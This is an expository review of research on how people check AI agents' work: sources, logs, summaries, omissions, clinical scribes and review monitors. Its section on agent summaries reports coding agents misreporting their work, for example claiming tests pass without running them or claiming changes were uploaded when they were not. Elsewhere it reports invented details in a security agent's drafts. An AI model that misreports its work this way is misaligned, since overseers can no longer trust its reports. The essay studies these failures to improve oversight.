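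The physicians' reasons for their preferences fit this pattern. In 119 of the 265 cases, the main reason was that the agent had cited literature or guidelines, and in 66 it was that the agent had corrected itself, though an agent can do either and still be wrong. When physicians rejected a trace, the most common reason was that the agent had repeated itself without making progress (21 of 50), followed by its misapplying evidence it had retrieved (15 of 50). Misapplied evidence is closer to what a reviewer needs to find, but the list of searches isn't enough to reveal it. She has to read the source and compare it with the patient's case.

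### Formulas in a spreadsheet

Data analysts face the same problem when an AI system writes their analysis. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a study, presented by Gu and colleagues in 2024, of how analysts check such work. The study found that some of their strategies followed the procedure and others examined the data, and it described the mental burden of checking. Agents now carry out longer analyses with less supervision, so this early study is useful mainly as a description of the task.

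In a spreadsheet, a reviewer can inspect the procedure directly. A formula records what the agent did and produces the numbers in the cells, so it always matches the computation, while a written summary may not. Sabouri and colleagues built an agent called Pista that pauses after each important change and shows the new formula, the cells the formula reads and fills, and an explanation. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula once instead of checking every result. Users can also question a step, edit it, or try an alternative without losing the original.

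Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Twelve were graduate students and four were financial analytics professionals. Both versions used the same underlying agent.

Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% with the plain version. Sessions with Pista averaged 2.12 identified problems, compared with 1.75 for the plain version, but this count includes problems that the software pointed out, and Sabouri and colleagues do not report the difference as statistically significant. Pista more clearly improved participants' understanding. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using Pista and 2.94 after using the plain version.

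Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in the work as it happens, because better ways of reviewing a finished result are not enough. Some participants described catching things they would otherwise have missed, but the success rates provide little evidence that taking part led to better spreadsheets. The study also changed many things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing the formulas, and only six of the 16 participants used that display. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant not needing to be as thorough, but that would be a real benefit only if Pista's work deserved the extra trust.

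### An agent in a security operations centre

The best evidence from everyday work comes from a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries the centre's logs and outside databases of known threats, then drafts a report for the analyst. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six other analysts used the agent on 108 tickets they chose themselves, and they signed the reports. Most of the centre's analysts were student employees, and only the more experienced ones had access to the agent.

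One analyst, when asked what it would take to trust the agent more, wanted "to see the pathway" to its conclusion. The interface displayed each reasoning step, tool call and raw result while the agent worked, and kept them afterwards. Banstola and colleagues do not say when the analyst made the remark, so it may predate any real use of the system. Either way, access to the full log was not enough to win analysts over, and they used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks.

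Analysts were reluctant to accept lookup results as text, even when the text was accurate, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then changed the software to also open the web page behind a lookup and attach a screenshot to the draft. After that change, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. The agent's share of the centre's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

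Banstola and colleagues attribute the rise to verifiability. The language model could invent a sentence about a lookup, but it could produce only text, so an analyst could be sure that a screenshot came from the software. The raw results in the log also came from the software, but an analyst had to find them and match them to the claims in the draft, which a screenshot next to the claim made unnecessary.

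There are other explanations. Analysts already attached screenshots to their own reports, so the new feature also saved them work. The researchers improved the layout of the draft in July, and analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent, which probably made it more useful too. The study has only three tickets from before the screenshots, too few to separate these causes. A screenshot also proves only that a page displayed a result. In the Brooklyn case, an authentic screenshot of the three First Department decisions would still leave the lawyer with the wrong deadline.

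The analysts reused all or part of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 72 and removed its recommended action in 34. They often had information that the agent lacked. For instance, the agent marked 15 tickets as uncertain where the alert concerned a tool that creates a tunnel into a private network. Analysts closed these as harmless because students at the university commonly run such tools on their own devices. In the vehicle experiment, too, people could correct the agent because they had information from outside it.

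But nobody independently established which verdicts were right. The analysts had read the agent's draft before they decided, so their agreement with it could be sound judgement or over-reliance. Banstola and colleagues find the corrections somewhat reassuring. They also note that the agent was an experimental system that analysts used at their own risk, which may have kept the analysts careful. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a security practitioner says that after the model works fine for a while, people can begin to skip the review because that is easier.

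A tool-call log can help analysts catch made-up details that a readable trace may not reveal. In one ticket, the agent's draft named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. The agent had made it up in a form that matched the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking the agent where the domain had come from. A text search of the log would have shown that no tool had returned the domain, without relying on the agent's answer. Software could run that search for every domain and address in a draft before an analyst reads it.

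The same search would not catch every error. Wang and colleagues distinguish a result that influenced a decision from one that justifies it, and a log can contain the first without the second. In another ticket, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The agent looked up the malware and then reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation. The lookup was real and its result was in the log, but nothing connected the malware to that computer. An analyst could use the log to find the evidence, but she had to judge for herself whether it supported the claim.

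## Sources and quoted passages

A reviewer will compare a claim with its evidence only if that takes a reasonable amount of time. Information makes an answer verifiable when it makes the answer easier to check than to produce.

Suppose a lawyer needs s hours to answer a question herself and c hours to check an agent's answer, and the agent is right with probability p. If she checks first and does her own research only when the answer fails the check, she spends c + (1 − p)s hours on average. This is less than s whenever c is less than ps. For a five-hour question and an agent that is right 80% of the time, checking saves time if it takes less than four hours. The calculation assumes that her check catches every error, but a glance at a source often misses some.

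### Why explanations rarely make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is "complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The argument has four premises:

1. A person who cannot check an answer can only trust the AI or ignore it, and neither policy makes the pair better than its better member.
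2. If an explanation makes checking cheap, she can accept the answers that pass and work out the others herself.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, for example which features it weighted most, and this does not establish whether the answer is right.
4. In many tasks nothing could establish it cheaply. No explanation can confirm a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

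Their example of a verifiable explanation is a highlighted route through a maze. Finding a route takes a long search, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. With explanations like that, even a poor AI is useful. If the AI solves only 10% of problems and a person solves 80% alone, the person can accept the 10% they can confirm and solve 80% of the rest, for a total of 82%. For a single decision, verifiability is therefore much more important than faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes how the AI really found the route.

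Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together did better than either alone every time. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and the pair did better than either alone in only three. In those three, the pair also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

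An explanation can also help without confirming anything. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even though she has not verified whether the patient has cancer. The First Department filter in the Brooklyn log is useful in the same way. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a fatal flaw, but they think this is rare because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. They add that an answer with a bad explanation may still be right, so the person has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time. The lost time matters less in professional work, because a lawyer who has to repeat an afternoon's research still benefits if seeing the flaw keeps her from giving wrong advice.

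Fok and Weld also allow that an explanation can help merely by making checking easier, as a route highlighted for 90% of its length would. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any explanation that helps could be said to make checking easier. The results were also already public when they decided which of the 29 explanations allowed verification. The theory is most useful for asking what a particular disclosure lets the reader check and how long the check will take.

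### The document, a passage or a justification

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from a text. They recruited 162 US adults online, 54 for each method, from the general public rather than from professional reviewers. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, drawn from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones.

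One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third read a language model's justification of the answer. The published averages imply roughly how often each group accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (implied) | Wrong answers rejected (implied) |
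|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's justification | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the justification missed well over half of the errors. They were only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an implied d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.9 for the passages and 2.0 for the article. The formats mainly affected people's threshold for accepting an answer, which the justification lowered and the passages raised. If a wrongly rejected answer only needs a second look, while a wrongly accepted one ends up in a medical dataset, the passages are the better of the two quick methods.

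The justification was less neutral than participants believed. The researchers told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, they had prompted the model to justify every answer, although it sometimes explained why a false one was wrong. A model that really checked the answer might do less harm.

All three groups were about equally accurate when the answer was a single fact, such as a location. When it was a list or a summary, such as the threats to a species, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the justification. They also did better than people with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary depends on, and people who saw only the passages accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they could not confirm them.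 Irons and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. A product could avoid the problem by showing the passage first and letting the reader open the full document from there, which neither short format in the experiment allowed.

### Links that people don't open

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not opened enough of the supporting material, so their figures describe people who looked at it, which many people don't do in ordinary use. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Half of the answers were wrong.

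| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a good disclosure should. But people with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and adding an explanation undid most of the improvement.

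Sources probably didn't help more because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so opening a source may help less than this difference suggests. Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although every source was real and most were accurate. Each link led to a whole web page, where the reader had to find the relevant figure. People who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question.

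Unopened links may still reassure people. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. When the AI was wrong, average confidence in the final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 with neither sources nor an explanation. Experiments in which researchers closely observe participants may overstate how much people check sources. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call and clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

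Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which made those errors easier to find. One put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million and still concluded that this was more than two thirds of the total. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Most people therefore missed or ignored the contradictions. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions could also explain part of the gap.

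### Reopening the page the agent used

When an agent works on the web, its evidence is often a page with a particular search entered and filters applied. An ordinary link usually loses that state. In the browser study, technology workers checked citations backed by screenshots, which preserve the state but don't let the reader change anything. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that reopens the page as the agent had it.

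HANSEL's developers first labelled every step in 96 runs by web agents. A run had about 12 steps on average, but only 25% of all steps contained anything a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter. It then opens each one in a live browser window, repeats the agent's recorded searches, clicks, scrolling and filter settings, and highlights the relevant parts in red.

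In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent has searched in Highland Park. The restored page shows Highland Park in the search box, with the student filter and price order set correctly. The user can change the location and find the right answer without setting up the search again. For the Brooklyn lawyer, the same kind of tool would reopen the case search with the First Department box ticked. She could tick the Second Department instead and find the decision the agent missed.

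Fourteen people recruited at a university tested HANSEL on eight everyday tasks, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. For comparison, they also used an interface that showed the agent's answer with ordinary links. Both interfaces included the full step-by-step trace. Only two participants had a background in law, and none of the tasks involved law.

HANSEL made checking faster. In the 88 trials that ended in a correct answer, people took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the ordinary interface. The estimated saving was nearly the same across all 112 trials (45 seconds) as in the successful ones (43 seconds), so the result does not depend on leaving out the time people spent reaching wrong answers.

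HANSEL's effect on the quality of checking is less certain. When the agent was wrong, participants ended with the right answer in 67.9% of trials with HANSEL and 60.7% without it, a difference of two trials out of 28. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it. Neither difference was significant. Confidence rose more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without examining whether those actions were right. People made the same mistake with the browser agent, whose steps looked sensible.

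The tool also depends on a model to choose the evidence. About 20% of the pages the model selected were not needed, and it missed about 14% of the pages that were needed. Missing pages are the more serious problem, because the reader may assume the selection is complete. An empty selection can still be informative. When asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from the model's training. HANSEL would have no page to display, so the user would see at once that the answer had no source.

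### Real sources that mislead

A source makes a claim easy to check only if it bears on the claim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call a citation "misgrounded" when the source does not support the statement or does not apply, for instance because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction. Between March and May 2024, they used over 200 legal questions to test LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search legal databases before answering. The tools gave false or misgrounded answers between 17% and 33% of the time. These rates are out of date because the tools and the models behind them have changed, but the errors still illustrate how an answer can link to a source that does not support it or does not apply.

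In one answer, a tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. Another answer presented a company's promise to its users as the court's ruling. A lawyer could find either mistake by reading the opinion.

Out-of-date law can be even harder to spot. Asked about the standard for abortion restrictions, one tool gave the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that described the old test but had not itself been overturned. A lawyer who ran that later case through a citator would have found nothing wrong. Magesh and colleagues also found that one tool took statements from overruled cases and gave no citation for them. They suspect that its software removed links to cases marked as bad law but kept the text based on them, so readers had no source for the claims that most needed checking.

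A newer benchmark, *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found the same kinds of error in current systems. It tested seven AI systems by having them write reports on 72 Chinese legal research tasks. Each citation was scored on whether the authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim. The three scores were multiplied, so a zero on any of them made the citation's score zero. The systems' averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The highest-scoring system covered little of what the tasks asked for and cited no cases. An expired law still earned half marks for existence, which is generous unless the dispute arose under the old law.

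One report said an appeal court had treated a transfer of land rights within a family as a gift contract. The judgment it cited was real, but a party had made that argument and the court had rejected it. Another report claimed that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not apply to property given in a divorce agreement. It cited an article of law that lets donors revoke gifts before transfer, with a few exceptions that don't mention divorce. The article was real, but it didn't support the claim and arguably implied the opposite.

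More searching did not reliably improve the citations. When Li and colleagues let one model search case law as well as statutes, its case citations rose from two to 146 across the 72 reports. The reports contained more legal support, but the average citation score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. A reviewer would have had far more to check, and each citation would have been slightly less likely to hold up.

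Removing invented citations solved only part of the problem. After the model revised its reports using a list of which citations existed, 98% of the remaining case citations were real, up from 80%, but their average score for supporting the claim fell from 0.83 to 0.76. When the model received the results of all three checks, that score rose to 0.95. The same checks then graded the revised reports, so some of the improvement may come from the model fitting its revisions to the checks. The benchmark involved no readers, so it doesn't estimate how many bad citations a lawyer would catch.

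A citation can pass all of these tests and still mislead, because the agent chose which passage to cite. In one version of Fok and Weld's maze, the question is which of three exits is nearest, and the AI highlights a route to one of them. The reader can confirm that the route is open, but she would need the shortest route to all three exits to confirm that the other two are farther away.

Many professional claims have this form. A doctor who is about to prescribe a blood thinner may need to know that the patient has never had a stomach bleed. A summary of her record can link to a clinic note that confirms a bleed, but no single note can confirm that she has never had one. Similarly, the Brooklyn lawyer can confirm that three decisions apply a six-year period, but she can't learn from them whether a binding decision applies a three-year period. To check that, she needs the search that produced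 the decisions, including its filters, in a form she can change and run again.

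## The agent's own summary and what it leaves out

Most people who delegate work to an agent start their review with its closing message, and many read little else. In interviews that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, 17 software developers said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

The agent writes the summary of its own work, which makes omissions harder to see than on older automation displays, where designers fixed the fields in advance. A missing value on such a display leaves a blank, but a summary has no fixed fields, so there is no visible gap where the agent left something out.

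### How much of the work reaches the summary

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the gap by comparing the final message of each coding session with the session's tool-call log. A language model split each message into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, by file name or command where they could and otherwise with a language model's help. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

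omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

The figure of one action in eleven comes from the average score of 0.906 over 5,115 sessions. Much of that score results from the rule that a claim can match only one action. Even "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as one. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. A four-claim summary of 59 actions must score at least 55/59, or 0.93, however well the agent chose its claims. The median score was 0.949, which in a session of 59 actions means three matches. A typical summary therefore came close to the lowest, and best, score its length allowed.

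Their second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the summary alone. A language model read only the summary and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. Its instructions told it not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. The score compares that list with the log:

F1 = 2 × (actions in both) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

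The mean F1 was 0.202 and the median 0.143. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 does not measure the share of actions recovered. A model that listed four of a log's 59 actions and made no errors would score 8/63, or 0.13. So this measure, too, mostly reflects how short the summaries are.

A thin summary is also not a reliable sign that the work went badly, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code.

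Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether summaries lean towards the plan when the agent has done something else. They defined divergence as the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. It averaged 0.357, and agents never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had planned. To measure lean, they took the share of the summary's steps that appear in order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in order in the log. A positive score means the summary resembles the plan more than the work. The median score was zero, so summaries had no general lean. But scores rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest from their plans, summaries tended to resemble the abandoned plan.

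Part of that rise follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Any sequence that the summary shares with the plan is then also in the log, so the index can be positive only after the agent has departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three records do not explain the trend, but that does not rule out this effect. They could measure it by giving each session another session's summary and seeing how much of the rise remained. The index also compares only the order of action types, so a summary that is closer to the plan than to the log is not necessarily false.

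A summary can reasonably leave out most of an agent's actions, such as opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant or rerunning a mistyped command. Most steps in the web-agent runs labelled for HANSEL were of this kind. An omission matters if the reader would have decided differently had she known about it, and a count of actions can't measure that. If the Brooklyn agent had reported every action except applying the court filter, its omission score would have been close to zero, but the lawyer would still have missed the deadline.

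### Claims with no action behind them

A summary can also describe things that never happened. About a third of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions concerned an outcome, such as "All tests pass". The agent that made that claim had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log ended with a check of which files had changed.

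The study can't show how often this happens. It used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple rules could not match, but this step failed its validation. The model agreed with the human coder on 55 of 99 hand-coded claims, with a kappa of 0.185 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model found support for 67% of these claims and the human coder for 36%. The model's overall result, that 35.3% of claims lacked support, is therefore unreliable, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it. The hand coding doesn't provide a rate either, because they picked the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts. An unsupported claim can also be true. For example, the agent that never ran the tests may have been right that they would pass.

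In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent did. They used a language model to find 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that something was finished, uploaded or tested when it was not. In over a quarter of those cases, the agent had falsely claimed to meet a condition the developer had set.

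That comes to about 3,600 episodes, or one for every six sessions. But it is based on a share of complaints, not of summaries, so it misses the worst cases, in which a developer believed a false summary and did not complain. Omissions are even less likely to appear, because a developer has to discover one before objecting to it.

Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting, since tests can check the code. The trend only weakly supports that idea, because it was not statistically significant within either kind of tool they studied, code editors or command lines, and a share can grow because other errors fell faster. The two studies also overlap, since all of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions come from SWE-chat, a public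 collection that supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions.

### Missing authorities

Williams argues that false claims and omissions in an AI-generated draft pose different problems for a lawyer. She can check a fabricated citation, a misquoted source or a misstated holding against the published decisions. But if the draft leaves out a controlling authority or a material fact, nothing in it shows that it is missing. He argues that she can find the omission only by redoing the work she gave to the tool, so reviewing the output cannot fulfil her duty "even in principle". Williams notes that a New York judge named the neglect of controlling Appellate Division decisions as a major fault of AI-generated filings, which is the error in the invented Brooklyn case.

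Williams contrasts drafting with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed collection of documents by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit. Because the collection is fixed, lawyers can estimate what the software missed. If they read 500 of 100,000 rejected documents and find two relevant ones, the software has probably missed about 400. A draft is a single piece of writing, with no rejected documents to sample.

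This is true of a lawyer who has only the draft, but it is too strong for one who also has a full record of the agent's searches, because legal research, unlike drafting, draws on a finite set of decisions in a database. Whether the record helps depends on how the agent missed the authority.

| How the agent missed the authority | What a full search record contains | What the lawyer still has to do |
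|---|---|---|
| A filter excluded it | The filter | Search again without the filter |
| The search found it, but the agent never opened it | Its name in the list of results | Open it |
| The agent read it and left it out | The opened document | Compare it with the draft |
| The search used different words from the decision | An ordinary-looking search | Think of better search terms |
| No search dealt with the question | Nothing on the question | Notice that the question arises |

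A wrong filter, an unopened result and an ignored decision all leave a trace that she can follow up in minutes. Williams's argument still holds for poor search terms and questions nobody asked, which leave no such trace. A search that found nothing needs particular care, because it may mean that no such decision exists or that the search was poor. She can judge which only if the record includes the exact search terms.

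Redoing the work is also less of an obstacle if a second agent does it. Suppose two agents search independently and find 12 and 10 relevant decisions, with eight in common. The second agent found eight of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If its 10 decisions are also two thirds of all the relevant ones, there are about 15 in total. The agents have found 14 between them, so one is probably still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But two agents built on the same model will tend to miss the same decisions, which makes the estimate too low.

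Both checks depend on the lawyer making the effort. Most participants in the experiment on factual questions never opened a source, so lawyers seem unlikely to read search filters unless the software puts them next to the conclusion.

### Omissions in clinical summaries

Medical researchers have counted omissions more often than legal researchers, because hospitals already use language models to write notes and summarise charts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California, Davis, of an "AI scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Physicians assessed 356 drafts from their own consultations in July and August 2024. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%.

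Omissions were more common than inventions but less often rated a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. Physicians gave that rating to seven of the 64 omissions and nine of the 41 inventions. These are small numbers, and each physician judged severity working alone. The serious omissions included a CT scan that the physician had discussed with the patient, and a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

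A chart summary condenses existing notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, commented on 147 summaries. Forty-six comments were about missing information and five were about invented or wrong information. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could take in so little text that some summaries covered only two notes. That explains only some of the gaps, because physicians also found that summaries left out facts from the notes they did cover. One summary left out that the patient was having tests for a kidney transplant.

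Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. This is plausible and agrees with Williams, but they did not test it. Their physicians could compare the summary with the notes, and Taylor and colleagues' physicians had been in the room, so both groups could identify omissions in ways that an ordinary reader of the summary could not.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a physician and one by GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. Because they had both versions, they could notice what one left out. The AI's summaries were less complete (a median of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5), equally correct and more concise. Total scores were the same because the AI's gain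 in conciseness offset its loss in completeness. Even so, both reviewers of a pair would have trusted the physician's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, and the AI's in 85.3%.

People leave things out too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, found that raters scored the AI's summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. In those cases, raters often said the AI's summary left out nothing important, and they faulted one clinician for a significant omission. All of these studies used systems from 2023 or 2024, so their error rates are probably out of date.

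Omissions were rare in one recent study. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as audio from simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Of the 2,160 items it had to record, it got 36 wrong and left out ten. The video probably helped, but the task may have helped too, because the scribe had to fill in a known set of items, such as the name, strength and dose of each medicine. Software can detect a blank in that kind of record without any clinical judgement. A summary of a complex patient, or of a day's legal research, has no set list of items to check it against.

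### What professions ask of a subordinate's report

Professions that depend on written reports have long had to decide what a report must contain when its reader did not see the work. US intelligence agencies have an unusually explicit standard. According to NIU, the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded reviews of how analysts reason and express uncertainty after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and requires analysts to:

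- describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
- explain what makes a judgement uncertain, including gaps in the information;
- separate what the sources contain from what the analyst assumes or concludes;
- assess plausible alternative explanations;
- acknowledge significant information that points the other way;
- explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

The directive requires analysts to state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of the argument or fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what would follow if it were wrong. It doesn't require a list of what the analyst did. The browser agent filled an important gap when it estimated the price of a child's aquarium ticket, and so did the Brooklyn agent when it assumed that First Department decisions governed the claim. The directive would have required both agents to disclose these assumptions.

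Clinicians choose what to include in a handover based on what the next clinician has to do. Mehri and colleagues describe a good discharge summary as one that gives the diagnoses, the course of treatment and the plan for follow-up. What is relevant therefore depends on the reader, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that the chart tool omitted some information because it used the same prompt for emergency physicians and primary care physicians. A legal research memo usually sets out the question, the assumed facts, a short answer and the authorities on both sides, so a supervising lawyer can object to an assumed fact without repeating the research.

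A developer who reads "I did not test this on Windows" knows to test it there, but coding agents rarely include such statements in their summaries. About 5% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted concerned something the agent had not done, or roughly one for every five summaries.

A written standard does not guarantee good reports even from people. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define the levels, and NIU notes that agencies applied the term inconsistently. The standard also relies on the writer to identify the linchpin assumption, which an agent may not be able to do.

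### Can a model pick out the decisions that matter?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for a closely related skill. It tests whether a model can read the record of another agent's software work and find the decisions that a person ought to check. It has three parts, each with 100 tasks:

- In one, the researchers deleted requirements from a document describing a program. The model has to find important behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions.
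- In another, they changed five behaviours of a program without causing any of its existing tests to fail. The model has to find the changes.
- The third uses real sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model has to name the decision that the user was about to object to and cite the evidence for it.

The second part shows that "all tests pass" is weak evidence even when it is true, because a program can pass every test and still do something other than what its document describes.

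The real sessions come closest to what a good summary would require. Eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. This rose to 37% to 61% when software first grouped each user request with the agent's actions and its reply. The models had the complete record up to the objection, so when they failed, they had the evidence but did not recognise the important decision. However, they ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and would probably do better with it set higher.

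In these sessions, the models were told that there was a decision to find. A useful monitor must also avoid reporting a decision when there isn't one, so Sun and colleagues tested three models on 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that did not.

| Model and form of the record | Flagged when a check was needed | Flagged when it was not | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original record | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
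| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped record | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3, original record | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3, grouped record | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3, original record | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3, grouped record | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

With the original record, none of the three models was much better than chance at telling which sessions needed a check. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so its flags were not very informative. Grouping the record helped all three models do this better. But if only one session in ten needed a check, even GLM-5.3 would raise mostly false alarms, with only about 27% of its flags justified.

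The benchmark relies on users' objections to identify the decisions that mattered, so it leaves out any that users never noticed. It covers only software, and nobody tested whether people who saw the flags made better decisions.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a review that the agent had to complete before reporting. They ran five research tasks, each once with the review and once without it. One task called for a live check of an outside service. Without the review, the agent reported that the check had passed. With it, the agent found in the records that it had made no live request and that the response was a stored copy, so it told the user that the connection was still unverified. Another task compared two methods of training a model. Without the review, the agent recommended one method after trying 167 settings for it and only one for the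 other, and did not mention that this made the comparison unfair. With the review, it disclosed the imbalance.

The researchers adapted the five tasks from known failures and ran each version only once, so the cases do not show how often the review would help. But they suggest that the agent's first summaries were incomplete partly because it had not examined its own records, since the same model, given the same task, could recognise each problem once the software made it examine them.

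## Stated confidence and known error rates

Plans, logs, sources and summaries all concern one piece of work, and none of them contains an error rate. A doctor who orders a blood test rarely asks how the analyser works, because she relies on studies of how often it is wrong. Some argue that professionals should treat AI agents the same way and ask how well an agent performs before asking how it did the work. Williams takes roughly this position for lawyers. He borrows three quantities from engineering risk analysis: how often a tool fails, how severe the failure is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm.

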